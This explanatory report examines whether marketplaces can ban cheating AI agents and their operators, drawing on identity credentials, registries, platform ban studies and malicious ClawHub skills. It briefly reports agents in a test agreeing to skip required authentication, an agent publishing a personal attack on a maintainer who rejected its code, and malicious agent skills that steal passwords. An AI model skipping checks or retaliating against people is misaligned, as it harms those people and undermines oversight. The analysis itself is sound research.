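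Similarity is also weaker evidence against an agent than against a person. Many operators build their agents from the same models, harnesses and tools. Reid and colleagues mention Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as examples of harnesses. If two honest operators choose the same components and give their agents the same job, the agents may use similar phrasing, call tools in the same order and make the same mistakes. On BNB Smart Chain, tens of thousands of registered agents have the same stock description.

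Suppose a banned agent ran on a popular model, and 300 of the next 1,000 newcomers use that model, including one run by the banned operator. A test that identified the model perfectly still couldn't distinguish that agent from the 299 honest ones. Blocking all 300 would be a class ban, and the operator could escape it by changing models.

A fingerprint of the agent's code is more exact but has the same weakness. All unmodified copies of an open-source agent share a fingerprint, and a trivial edit produces a new one. The system Zhang and colleagues propose would therefore tie the code to a responsible user as well. So far they have measured the overhead of running the proofs and simulated attacks on the reputation system, but neither shows how well a network would recognise a modified agent. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps researchers still need to fill.

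An agent's actions may identify its operator more reliably than its writing style. An operator who wants to repeat a profitable fraud has to offer similar goods to similar buyers, just as Wikipedia's evaders returned to the same pages. Such overlap is stronger evidence on Wikipedia, where two strangers seldom edit the same few pages out of millions, than in a market with a hundred kinds of service, where honest competitors overlap all the time. Payment trails can link identities when behaviour doesn't, though the funding families on ERC-8004 may also include strangers who used the same cryptocurrency exchange.

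A network can reduce the harm from such mistakes by requiring a stake from a newcomer it suspects instead of refusing entry. In the running example, a wrongly suspected honest operator would lose about 6 by posting the stake of 61.5, compared with 89 from being shut out. The stake would also discourage a returning cheat from cheating again, but it would do little to deter the original offence, because an operator who planned to behave after returning could expect to get the money back.

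## Can a ban follow the person or company behind the agent?

A network that can't tell strangers apart can rely on a government office, a bank or a company with an iris scanner to check that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before. The network can then ban the person instead of the account. If the check worked perfectly, the ban would be permanent and the network would have no need to mistreat newcomers. But users may not want every marketplace to know who they are, and a banned person has a reason to use somebody else's identity.

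### An identifier that its holder cannot replace

Friedman and Resnick proposed such a scheme in 2001 as an alternative to dues and entry fees. A trusted intermediary issues "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, at most one per person for each social arena, such as a support group or an auction site. People may still use ordinary, replaceable names, but other members distrust anyone who does. Someone who uses a once-in-a-lifetime identifier has in effect promised not to come back as somebody else, so members can trust them from the first day. In the game, this restores almost full cooperation, and unlike an entry fee, it doesn't drive out players with low payoffs.

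The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. In Friedman and Resnick's illustration, the applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, so the applicant can show the group a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

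A blind signature can do the same. Hal Finney had already suggested using one to limit each person to a single pseudonym on a mailing list, in a message quoted in *Re: Pseudonyms and Reputations* (1994). The intermediary could still guess who owns a new pseudonym if it appears just after someone's request, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs.

### One pseudonym per person in each market

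Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, developed the idea for an internet on which software can pass for a person. A personhood credential is a cryptographic proof that its holder is a distinct person, which need not reveal who. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at every service. The proposal leaves the technical method open, but in a marketplace for agents it could work as follows:

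1. The issuer checks the applicant, for example against a passport, and confirms that it hasn't given this person a credential before.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it without seeing it.
3. When the person joins the marketplace, the phone combines the secret with the marketplace's name to calculate a pseudonym. The same inputs always produce the same pseudonym, but nobody can work backwards to the secret. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the issuer signed the secret without revealing either the secret or the signature.
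4. The person authorises one or more agents to act under the pseudonym.
5. If an agent cheats, the marketplace blocks the pseudonym. The operator can build another agent with a new key, but the phone can only produce the same pseudonym, and the marketplace refuses it.

The marketplace never learns anyone's name, and it can't match its pseudonyms with another marketplace's, even if the two marketplaces and the issuer pool their records.

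With such a scheme, a marketplace could deter cheating without banning anyone for life. In the running example, a suspension of k rounds costs the operator 90 − 90 × 0.9^k. With an 80% chance of detection, twelve rounds are enough, because the expected loss of 51.7 exceeds the gain of 50. This suspension is about as long as the eleven rounds of dues that the market needed when identities were almost free, but it applies only to agents caught breaking the rules. An honest newcomer therefore starts with a business worth 90 instead of 28.2.

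Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where AI assistants post listings and haggle for anonymous owners. An owner who fails to deal with harm an assistant causes temporarily loses the ability to vouch for any assistant. The researchers argue this could work even if verification were voluntary, because honest owners would want to verify their assistants and buyers would become suspicious of unverified ones. This prediction comes from economic theory, and the paper doesn't test it.

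### How far the ban reaches

The pseudonym is different at every service, so the ban applies only within one marketplace. A banned operator can take the same agent to a competitor. If the agent could earn 8 a round there instead of 10, the ban would cost the operator only 18, and the expected loss from cheating would be 14.4. The ban deters cheating only if the operator's best alternative pays no more than about 3 a round.

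Friedman and Resnick saw this problem when they asked how broad an arena should be. One identifier could cover eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, everything on eBay, or every auction site. In a broader arena, a bad record follows its owner to more places, but other people can also connect activities the owner wants to keep apart. Their example is a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

A second gap comes from having several issuers. Adler and colleagues favour this so that no single institution decides who counts as a person, but it lets one person hold several credentials. Suppose a marketplace accepts three issuers and enrolling with each costs almost nothing. An operator can then cheat until the marketplace has blocked two pseudonyms. At an 80% detection rate, that takes an average of 2.5 frauds, which bring in 125. Honest trading earns more only once the operator has one pseudonym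 left. The credentials limit the damage each person can do, as Adler and colleagues intended, but they don't deter the first frauds. A marketplace that accepted only one issuer would close the gap, but that issuer could then decide who may trade.

### What issuers have built so far

In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, describes a growing private market in such credentials. Some issuers use biometrics, and others use government documents, vouching by other users, or a trusted device.

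World, formerly Worldcoin, is possibly the best-known private issuer. It scans a person's iris, converts the scan into a code, and issues an ID if the code is new. According to Adler and colleagues, it had announced six million sign-ups by July 2024. Authorities in several countries have investigated or suspended its collection of biometric data. Early on, it rewarded sign-ups with a speculative cryptocurrency, which raised doubts about whether people understood the risks.

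An issuer that verifies people poorly can undermine every ban that relies on its IDs. In leaked audio from 2025, the founder of another issuer, Humanity Protocol, admitted that it had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million IDs as human. A marketplace that accepted all nine million could not have assumed that a banned operator had only one ID. The marketplace could stop accepting the issuer's IDs, but then the million verified people would lose access too.

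Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that proof-of-personhood credentials need mass adoption to make a large difference. Until then, a marketplace could let newcomers either show a credential or post a stake.

### Identifiers for agents

A personhood credential shows that somebody is behind an agent, but a victim can't use it to find out whom to sue. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry design from a workshop held that August. An agent would register its principal, the person or company responsible for it, and receive a pseudonymous identifier that works like a car's number plate. Other parties could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for more information. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and release it through legal process if the agent caused harm. Agents would need stronger identification to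 open a bank account or order biological materials than to make a small purchase.

Being able to trace an operator doesn't automatically keep them out. If every new agent gets a new identifier, a marketplace that blocks one identifier won't recognise the operator's next agent. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify whether one principal's agents would share an identifier within a given market.

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) sets out an agent-identity layer for China that gives each person a stable reference covering all their agents. Sub-agents that share their parent agent's server inherit the link. But the credential an agent shows to a service omits the reference, so to bar the person's later agents, the service would apparently need help from the body that holds the reference. Chinese law doesn't require people to link their agents, and the pressure to do so will depend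 on how many services demand it.

Banning the principal also avoids having to decide which copies count as the same agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that a rule of one account per agent would need a definition of a unique agent, based on its model, operator and declared capabilities. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record the genealogy of agents that operators copy, split or merge. If every copy is linked to the same pseudonym, the marketplace can block them all without deciding which is the original.

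In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) try to establish an agent's identity without a central registrar. They combine a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a signed delegation from its owner. In their example, an owner allows an agent to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The owner withdraws permission when the agent becomes unusually slow, which may mean somebody has swapped its model. Large trades wait about 13 minutes before they go through, so the withdrawal stops one already in the queue.

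This gives owners more control over their agents, but it doesn't help a marketplace keep an owner out. Ramil and colleagues claim "Sybil and impersonation resistance" in one theorem, but they prove only that nobody can pose as a registered agent without that agent's key. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop anyone from creating large numbers of new identities, and they rely on blockchain fees to prevent it. Despite such fees, operators registered more than 170,000 agents under ERC-8004, most of them placeholders. The owner's identifier can also be just a key, so a banned owner can generate another. Ramil and colleagues concede that their system can attribute an agent's actions to an owner but can't make a pseudonymous owner pay more than they have already deposited.

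Businesses also depend on a sound check of the owner. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes proposals for a registry that lists an owner of record for every agent identity, and for credentials that tie an agent to its human or corporate owner. Ayers, in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, calls for a "Know Your Agent" framework modelled on the checks banks make on customers. It would establish who the agent is, what it may do and for whom, who is accountable for each action, and whether it stays within its limits. He says the framework would collapse without reliable checks on the people and organisations behind the agents. Ayers runs Socure, which sells identity checks, so he has an interest in the idea.

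### What a signed request identifies

Many websites just want to know which company sent an agent and don't need a credential from every visitor. Bots have traditionally identified themselves with a line of text that anyone could copy. *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026) explains how a protocol called Web Bot Auth replaces that text with a signature. The company running the bot signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against the company's public key in a registry. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard already sign agent traffic this way.

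The signature identifies the company but not the customer using the agent. If one of a company's million customers uses its agent to commit fraud, the website can block all of the company's agents, which amounts to a class ban on the other 999,999 customers. Or it can complain to the company and hope the company closes the right account. The company probably knows which customer sent the request, and closing the account would also cut that customer off from the model. But the customer could move to another provider, or run an open model on a rented server and send unsigned requests.

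To identify the user, Srinivasan points to x402, a payment system in which an agent can present a signature from its user's cryptocurrency wallet. The signature proves that the wallet's holder authorised the agent, but an operator can create another wallet for free. A wallet with 10,000 clean transactions is worth keeping only if merchants treat new wallets worse, so this system still relies on dues.

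Card networks and technology companies have their own versions. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which attaches the user's signed authorisation to the details of a transaction. Ordinary software should enforce these checks instead of leaving them to the agents' judgement. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a test in which language-model agents were supposed to authenticate each other but occasionally agreed to skip the step entirely.

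### Legal identity checks on sellers

The law already requires online marketplaces to identify many of their human sellers. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act in the United States has covered anyone who, within a year, makes at least 200 sales of new consumer goods worth a total of $5,000 or more on an online marketplace. The marketplace must collect and verify the seller's bank, tax and contact details, and suspend sellers who don't provide them. Sellers with annual revenue of at least $20,000 must also give buyers their name and address.

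The European Union's Digital Services Act covers traders regardless of how much they sell, although it exempts small platforms. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the platform must obtain the trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any company registration number. The platform must make its best efforts to check this information, and must suspend a trader who doesn't correct errors.

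A marketplace can compare a verified tax number or identity document with its list of banned sellers, although neither law was written to stop banned sellers from returning. Under the American threshold, a banned seller can open a new account and make 199 sales before the law requires any check, and an operator with many agents can spread sales across many such accounts to stay below it. The American law also covers only physical goods, and the European rule covers only sales to consumers, so neither would apply to an agent that sells research to other companies' agents.

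So far, regulators have focused on the marketplaces' own conduct. In 2025, the shopping site Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle the US government's claims that it hadn't given shoppers the required information about sellers or a proper way to report suspicious ones. The same year, the European Commission made AliExpress's promises on tracing traders legally binding. Neither case produced a count of the banned sellers who came back.

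### Borrowed people and disposable companies

Once a ban attaches to a person, their cheapest way back may be to borrow someone else's credential. The price of borrowing one then replaces c in the deterrence condition, so in the running example that price would have to be at least 62.5 for the ban to deter.

Friedman and Resnick expected most people to refuse to lend their identity, because the key that proves who they are would also give a borrower access to much else. But with a separate pseudonym for each service, a person can join one marketplace and lend only that account. Someone who never intended to trade there loses almost nothing when the marketplace bans the pseudonym, so they might rent it out for a few dollars.

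Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which people pass the personhood check and then hand their accounts to AI systems, much as workers now solve CAPTCHA puzzles for bots at a fraction of a cent each. They cite an estimate that the underground market in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. If each credential allows only one account, an operator must find another person willing to hand over an account after every ban. Frequent rechecks would also help, because that person would have to stay available and would probably charge more, but the rechecks would annoy honest users.

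Issuers have to be able to help people who lose their phones, but replacing lost credentials gives banned operators another way to return. If the issuer cancels the old credential and issues one with a new secret, a banned operator can report a loss and come back under a new pseudonym. Adler and colleagues recognise that making replacement easier also makes the limit of one credential per person harder to enforce.

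Companies are a separate problem because one person can own many of them. A marketplace that bans a company also has to ban the people who control it, or they can register another one. They may hide behind a hired director, which is another way of renting somebody's identity. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a new type of company that humans would own but AI agents would run, and that Delaware has a similar proposal. They warn that an owner could shift liability onto such a company. Unless bans also reached the owner, the owner could easily replace a banned company with one of these.

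### Agents nobody claims and owners who did nothing wrong

Some agents have no operator that anyone can find. DiResta describes MJ Rathbun, an agent that submitted code to the charting software matplotlib. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Its operator was hard to identify and never had to take responsibility. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about AI systems that act on no human's behalf and might run on poorly monitored computers.

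A project that required a credential could have refused Rathbun's contribution, but it couldn't have stopped the blog post. An agent with money might also get around the requirement. DiResta mentions RentAHuman, a service agents use to hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could presumably hire someone to pass a personhood check.

The opposite problem arises when an operator takes responsibility for an agent that misbehaves because of a fault in somebody else's model. Suppose an honest operator's agent breaks a rule unprompted in 1% of rounds, and the marketplace catches and bans it 80% of the time. If a new identity costs 1, the ban hardly matters. But if operators can't replace their pseudonyms and bans are permanent, about 55% of such operators will be banned within a hundred rounds. With the twelve-round suspension, they would spend about 9% of their time suspended.

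Making operators bear some of this risk is reasonable, since they choose the model, set the agent's permissions and keep the profits. A ban gives them a reason to choose carefully. But a small business can't inspect a large model for hidden faults, and banning the business won't fix those faults.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that each agent's profile should list its models, its provider and the tests it has been through. If agents belonging to many unrelated operators failed in the same way, the marketplace could suspend every agent running on their shared model until the developer fixed it, and leave the operators' records unchanged. A signed record of what the owner authorised, as in Google's payment protocol, would help show whether the agent had exceeded its instructions. Dishonest operators would also blame the model, so the marketplace couldn't accept that excuse too readily, and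 operators would need a way to appeal.

### Privacy and access

People may speak and trade less freely if they fear that a credential will expose them, even when the cryptography works. Adler and colleagues reply that the credential can't link someone's activity across services, but they accept that websites can still track people by other means, such as their browsers. A person who runs several agents in one marketplace also gives up some privacy, because the agents share a pseudonym. This makes the ban effective, but it also lets the marketplace link everything the agents do to one customer.

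Credentials can also shut people out. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. DiResta notes that failures in the biometric checks of Aadhaar, India's digital identity system, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations. She proposes offering several ways to qualify and a simple process for correcting mistakes. But each additional issuer that a marketplace accepts could give a banned operator another pseudonym.

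Credentials may also spread to places where they do more harm than good. The American Social Security card once stated that it was not for identification, but government agencies, banks and other companies gradually adopted the number as a national identifier. In a survey by DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, over three-quarters of people were willing to show a credential to a bank or a health service, but only about a quarter would show one on social media. DiResta wants high-stakes services to require strong proof and much of the internet to remain open to unverified users.

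Srinivasan is also concerned that if websites admit only agents approved by a handful of identity providers, those providers could become a cartel, and the cost of compliance could drive out hobbyists and open-source developers. Srinivasan suggests simpler registration for small developers and exemptions for minor activity. But a banned operator could use those exemptions to return, so a marketplace would have to limit unverified agents to jobs with little to steal.

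## What have bans achieved on platforms used by people?

eBay, Reddit and Wikipedia have spent two decades banning people who could open another account for little or nothing. Their records are the best evidence on whether bans change conduct when identities are cheap. Several bans clearly improved the platform that imposed them. It is much harder to tell what became of the people, because researchers can follow an account but usually can't see who opens the next one.

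### Sellers whose conduct worsens before they leave

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Before a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales grew by 5% on average. Afterwards they shrank by 8%. If each rate held for ten weeks, a seller with a negative rating would have about a quarter of the sales of one without. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, but each did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

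This is how a seller with a replaceable identity should behave. The first bad rating lowers V_old, the value of the present identity, so the seller has less to lose by cheating again. Once V_old falls below the value of a fresh identity minus the cost of getting one, the seller does better to leave, even without a ban. Cabral and Hortacsu modelled this in an earlier version of the paper. They predicted that sellers with poor records would leave and possibly return under another name, and that some sellers would build up good feedback by buying instead of selling.

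But a seller who falls ill or runs out of money may also deliver late, collect complaints and then close the business. A feedback history ends the same way whether the seller quit, was suspended or started trading under another name. The eBay data support the idea that sellers run down a reputation before abandoning it, but they don't show how many sellers came back or whether suspension made anyone more honest.

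Drug markets on the dark web face a harder version of the problem because vendors use pseudonyms and victims can't go to court. Many markets charge new vendors a bond, and some waive it for vendors who use the same cryptographic key to prove they have a good record on another market. The bond works like the stakes discussed earlier, but its effect on fraud is hard to isolate because these markets also use ratings and hold payments in escrow. Vendors also have to trust whoever holds the money. In 2015, the people running Evolution, then one of the largest of these markets, shut it down and disappeared with their customers' funds.

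### Four cents for a new account

The trade in Twitter accounts is probably the closest human parallel to a network of easily replaced agents. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying 121,027 accounts, with Twitter's permission, from 27 merchants who registered accounts in bulk with software and sold them to spammers. The median price was four cents. To get past Twitter's defences, the merchants used thousands of hijacked computers, commercial CAPTCHA-solving services, and fraudulent email addresses. They also stockpiled accounts for months, because Twitter needed stronger evidence before it would disable an older account. An operator of AI agents could likewise age spare identities to avoid whatever a platform demands of newcomers.

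The researchers found that each merchant's software left traces, such as a pattern in the invented names or a registration form completed in under a second. They searched a year of registrations for these traces and identified several million accounts. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including ones that had not yet sent any spam.

Immediately afterwards, the team ordered 14,067 more accounts, and 90% of them arrived already suspended. Two weeks later, 54% of a new batch arrived suspended. The merchants had barely raised their prices. At four cents an account, a spammer who got no replacements for suspended accounts would have paid about 40 cents for each working account just after the purge, and about nine cents two weeks later. Both prices are far below the $62.50 that a new identity has to cost in the running example before a ban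 deters.

The purge did destroy the merchants' stock, and in a typical month they had supplied 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would require catching the merchants' accounts at registration and making registration more expensive. The merchants' price lists suggest that phone verification, a common check, raises the price of a Facebook account from about $0.10 to between $0.45 and $1.50, although the team did not have permission to buy accounts and confirm that the offers were genuine.

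Very few honest users seem to have lost their accounts. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. This gives an estimate that more than 99.99% of the suspensions were correct, but it leaves out mistakes that users didn't appeal, so the true error rate may be higher.

The trade in accounts has survived. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025) counted over 100 web domains, all registered that month, that advertised aged or verified accounts. Criminals often get such accounts by hacking or phishing the owners, so the buyer gets a real person's history as well as a new name.

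### What happened when Reddit closed forums

In 2015, Reddit closed a large racist forum and r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked overweight people. It did not ban their members, who could still post elsewhere on the site. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) matched each regular member with a user of similar forums whose account was similar in age, popularity and activity.

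| | r/fatpeoplehate | Matched users | Racist forum | Matched users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts followed | 22,211 | 22,211 | 3,347 | 3,347 |
| Stopped posting after the closure | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

To measure hate speech, the researchers listed words that were far more common in the two forums than on the rest of Reddit, then manually selected those used mainly as insults. Among accounts that stayed active, members had used these words more than their matches before the closures, but afterwards the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum. Use of these words did not increase significantly in the forums where displaced members became more active.

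Much of that drop may be automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier analysis included posts in the closed forums. A user who had used slurs only in r/fatpeoplehate would show a drop of 100% even if their behavior elsewhere stayed the same.

Their own study leaves those posts out. In June 2020, after moderators of some of its largest forums called for action, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums for hateful content, again without suspending their users. Di Lizia and Shevchenko identified about 189,000 accounts that had commented in the larger closed forums and compared them with other accounts before and after the closures, using more than 1.8 billion comments. In the remaining forums, the affected users' comments contained about 20% fewer slurs. The drop persisted when the researchers compared comments in the same discussion,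 so it was not merely the result of people moving to politer forums. The method can't detect hateful comments that contain no known slur.

The 2015 figures measure the drop in abuse Reddit hosted from these accounts, while the 20% figure is a better guide to how much people changed. The two sets of closures also affected activity differently. After the 2020 closures, affected users were no more likely than others to leave, and the closed forums' most active members commented more elsewhere on Reddit. The paper gives this increase as 10% in its introduction and about 5% in its results.

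Some of the people who seemed to leave Reddit in 2015 may have stayed under other names. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the owner of an inactive account really left. A member who switched to a new account would have dropped out of the group they followed. If the new account joined one of the forums that took in displaced members, its posts should have counted among those of the forum's other users, who showed no significant increase in hate words. The researchers would not have noticed the account anywhere else on Reddit.

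Other users left for competing sites. The researchers found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where a forum of the same name continued. That was about 7% of the members they had followed. Some matches may be coincidences, and the count misses anyone who chose a new name. They concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and probably had not made the internet as a whole less hateful. In 2020, Di Lizia and Shevchenko couldn't follow users to other sites either, but they note that Parler, then the largest right-wing alternative, had no surge in membership linked to the closures.

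After Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate in 2015, members immediately set up replacements on the site, including r/fatpeoplehate1 and r/fatpeoplehate2. Within weeks, Reddit had closed them or they had died out. A new forum is easy to create but of little use until many people find it, and Reddit kept closing the replacements before that could happen.

Bans on prominent individuals may work for a similar reason. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite work by Müller and Schwarz, who found that Donald Trump's followers became less toxic after Twitter removed his account, and by Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, who found that audiences saw and produced less hateful content after Facebook removed the leaders of hate organisations. A famous person can open a new account in a minute but can't use it to reach the old audience without being recognised, whereas an anonymous seller doesn't need an existing audience.

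These cases may also make bans look more effective than they generally are, because researchers have tended to study notorious communities. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, by Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, describes the evidence on community bans as partial and mixed.

### Temporary blocks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's moderators block individual accounts and publish a log of every block. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) uses this log to follow 6,026 editors after their first temporary block, usually for offences such as personal attacks or repeatedly overriding other people's edits. All had been active for at least a month, which excluded accounts created only for vandalism. The median block lasted one day.

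Within six months, moderators had blocked 38.5% of these editors again, and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 18%, but that can't be right for the whole group. Just over half were eventually blocked again, half of those within 32 days, which already makes 26%.)

Longer blocks drove more people away but didn't make those who stayed less likely to reoffend. This seems to conflict with the deterrence condition, in which an offender loses more from a longer suspension. But moderators choose the length of a block, and if they gave longer blocks to people who were already more likely to reoffend, that could hide a deterrent effect.

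Editors' attitudes to the block seemed to matter more. Those who apologised reoffended less, and those who called the block unfair reoffended more. Editors also reoffended much less when a moderator shortened their block after an appeal, but moderators probably did this for people who already seemed likely to behave, so the leniency may not have caused the improvement.

An editor who "departed" may also have come back under another name. Niverthi and colleagues' study of ban evaders shows that this happens, but not how often after a short block. Editors had less reason to do it here, since they could wait a day and keep their history.

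### Why a platform may not want an effective ban

An operator who cheats and then discards the identity keeps the gain, while the victim loses money, moderators have to deal with the complaint, and honest newcomers have to pay dues. Economists call these harms externalities because the operator has no reason to take them into account. An operator who had to keep the same identity would bear part of the harm.

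The platform could correct this by keeping offenders out, but it doesn't bear the full cost either. Suppose a marketplace collects a fee of 1 a round from each agent. At the discount factor of 0.9, one agent's future fees are worth 9 today. Each fraud costs a buyer 50, and costs the marketplace 4 because some disappointed buyers shop elsewhere. A permanent ban is worthwhile for the buyers and the marketplace together if it prevents a single fraud, but it has to prevent at least three to be worthwhile for the marketplace alone.

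Easy re-entry worsens the marketplace's incentives. If a banned operator returns the same afternoon, the marketplace keeps collecting the fee, so it can report thousands of bans to its customers and lose hardly any business. An effective ban would cost it 9 in lost fees, plus whatever it spent on recognising the operator.

Platforms that sell advertising earn money from attention instead, and abusive users may attract plenty of it. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite an experiment in which reducing people's exposure to toxic content also reduced their activity. By contrast, their own study found that Reddit's most affected users became more active after the closures. But Reddit kept those users, and a platform that permanently excluded them would lose all their posting and reading.

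### What entry rules cost

A platform can also make it harder for banned users to return by requiring more of everyone who joins, but it may lose people it wants. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) measured that loss on 136 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, hosted by the company Wikia. These wikis had let people edit without an account until a settings change required one. Accounts were free and quick to create.

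The researchers compared each wiki in the eight weeks before and after the change, adjusting for its existing trend. The table gives their estimates for a typical wiki at the moment of the change.

| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts contributing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |
| Edits that somebody later undid | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | −34% |
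| Lasting content | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The last row counts each word once for every later version of the page in which it survived, up to a limit of seven.

The rule worked very well against bad edits, but for each bad edit it prevented, the wiki also lost about six good ones, meaning edits that nobody would have undone. Some of these were no real loss, because they would only have removed vandalism that the rule prevented. Even if every prevented bad edit had needed its own repair, the wiki would still have lost about five other good edits for each.

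Members who already had accounts also contributed less, even though the only new requirement for them was to log in. The number of their edits that nobody undid fell by more than a third. Hill and Shaw think strangers' contributions, including rough ones, prompt regular members to improve a page.

The results varied widely between wikis. Around 60% lost good edits, while most of the others gained some. The number of new accounts rose on average, but it fell on more wikis than it rose. Administrators had requested or agreed to the rule, so these wikis may have had worse vandalism than most. The estimates cover only the weeks around the change, so they can't show whether a cleaner wiki would have attracted better contributors after a year or two.

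From the late 2000s, South Korea required websites with more than 100,000 daily users to verify the identity of anyone who posted. People posted fewer comments, but there was no convincing evidence that illegal or malicious posts had become much rarer, and users could move to foreign sites that the rule didn't cover. The country's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, partly because the authorities could already trace and punish offenders after they posted.

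### Which results depend on the users being human

The findings from Twitter should apply to AI agents almost unchanged, because software was already registering the accounts, buyers treated them as disposable, and merchants restocked within two weeks. The behaviour of eBay's departing sellers should also carry over, because it depends on how much a damaged reputation is worth, not on anything specific to people. An operator who can calculate when a reputation has started to lose value may even time the final fraud better than a human seller would. A marketplace that depends on fees from agents' transactions will have the same reasons to tolerate a profitable offender.

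The success of Reddit's closures is a less reliable guide to banning AI agents. Reviving a closed forum required thousands of people to find the same new address and keep posting there while it was still nearly empty. An operator with a thousand agents can send them all to a new address with one instruction. The drop in slurs in 2020 took about ten weeks to level off. Di Lizia and Shevchenko think this may be because members had been carrying the closed forums' habits into other discussions and gradually stopped. A language-model agent may also pick up the tone of the conversations it reads, but abuse that comes from its instructions won't fade with time.

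Many of the Wikipedia editors had put months or years into one account, and some were hurt or angry enough to leave over a one-day block. An agent has no comparable attachment to its account, and its operator has one only if the account's record is valuable or took effort to build. The apparent benefit of a fair appeal might extend to operators who want to keep an account with a good record, but the chance to appeal gives an operator with a dozen spare accounts little reason to follow the rules.

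The wiki results probably overstate how many useful contributions a network of agents would lose by requiring free accounts. A person who wants to correct a comma may give up at a registration form, while an agent can complete it in a second. For the same reason, the form would stop few dishonest agents. Fees, stakes and identity checks are different because a person or company has to pay money or show documents. A hobbyist with a useful agent may decide not to bother, as many of the wikis' casual editors did.

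## What has happened when agents and tools were removed from real networks?

Registries of tools for AI agents removed hundreds of malicious listings in 2026. Many of the removals were quick, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the publishers came back. In the autumn of that year, several large companies blocked other firms' agents regardless of how each agent behaved.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

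OpenClaw is an open-source agent that learns new tasks from "skills", folders of written instructions and sometimes code. People publish skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. A skill can use whatever access its user has given the agent, so a malicious one can steal passwords or install malware. In these cases a ban applies to the skill's publisher, who gains from the misconduct just as the operator of a dishonest agent would.

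Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, examined 66,157 skills collected from ClawHub on 20 April. Their scanner translates a skill's instructions into simple program steps, combines these with the skill's code, and traces where private data could go. It flagged 2,473 skills, which the researchers ran in isolated test environments. After reviewing the evidence by hand, they confirmed that 627 were malicious. By 15 July, they could find only 23 of the 627 in ClawHub's records, all labelled malicious or suspicious. The other 96% had disappeared, but the study doesn't give the dates of removal. An earlier study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

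A few accounts published most of the malware. Two accounts supplied 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, and two supplied 569 of the 703 in *MalSkillBench* (2026), whose sample probably overlaps with theirs. A registry can therefore remove hundreds of malicious skills by closing two accounts. But a single account could also publish hundreds before anyone stopped it.

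### What came back

On 2 February 2026, the security company Snyk found malware in a skill that posed as ClawHub's own management tool and had 7,743 downloads. According to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, ClawHub removed the skill the next day. Later that day, Snyk found a renamed version, which already had nearly 100 installations. Snyk attributed both versions to the username zaycv. ClawHub had apparently removed the listing without closing the account, so the publisher didn't need a new identity to return.

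Twenty of zaycv's skills were in the snapshot that Zhao and colleagues collected more than ten weeks after Snyk named the account. Either ClawHub had left them up, or the snapshot included skills that ClawHub had removed. The second is possible because ClawHub also kept a public archive on GitHub. In February, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* reported that removed skills stayed in this archive, which many people were copying for their own use. By June the archive was no longer accessible, which Xiong and Zhang (2026) discovered when they tried to update their data for *After the Party*.

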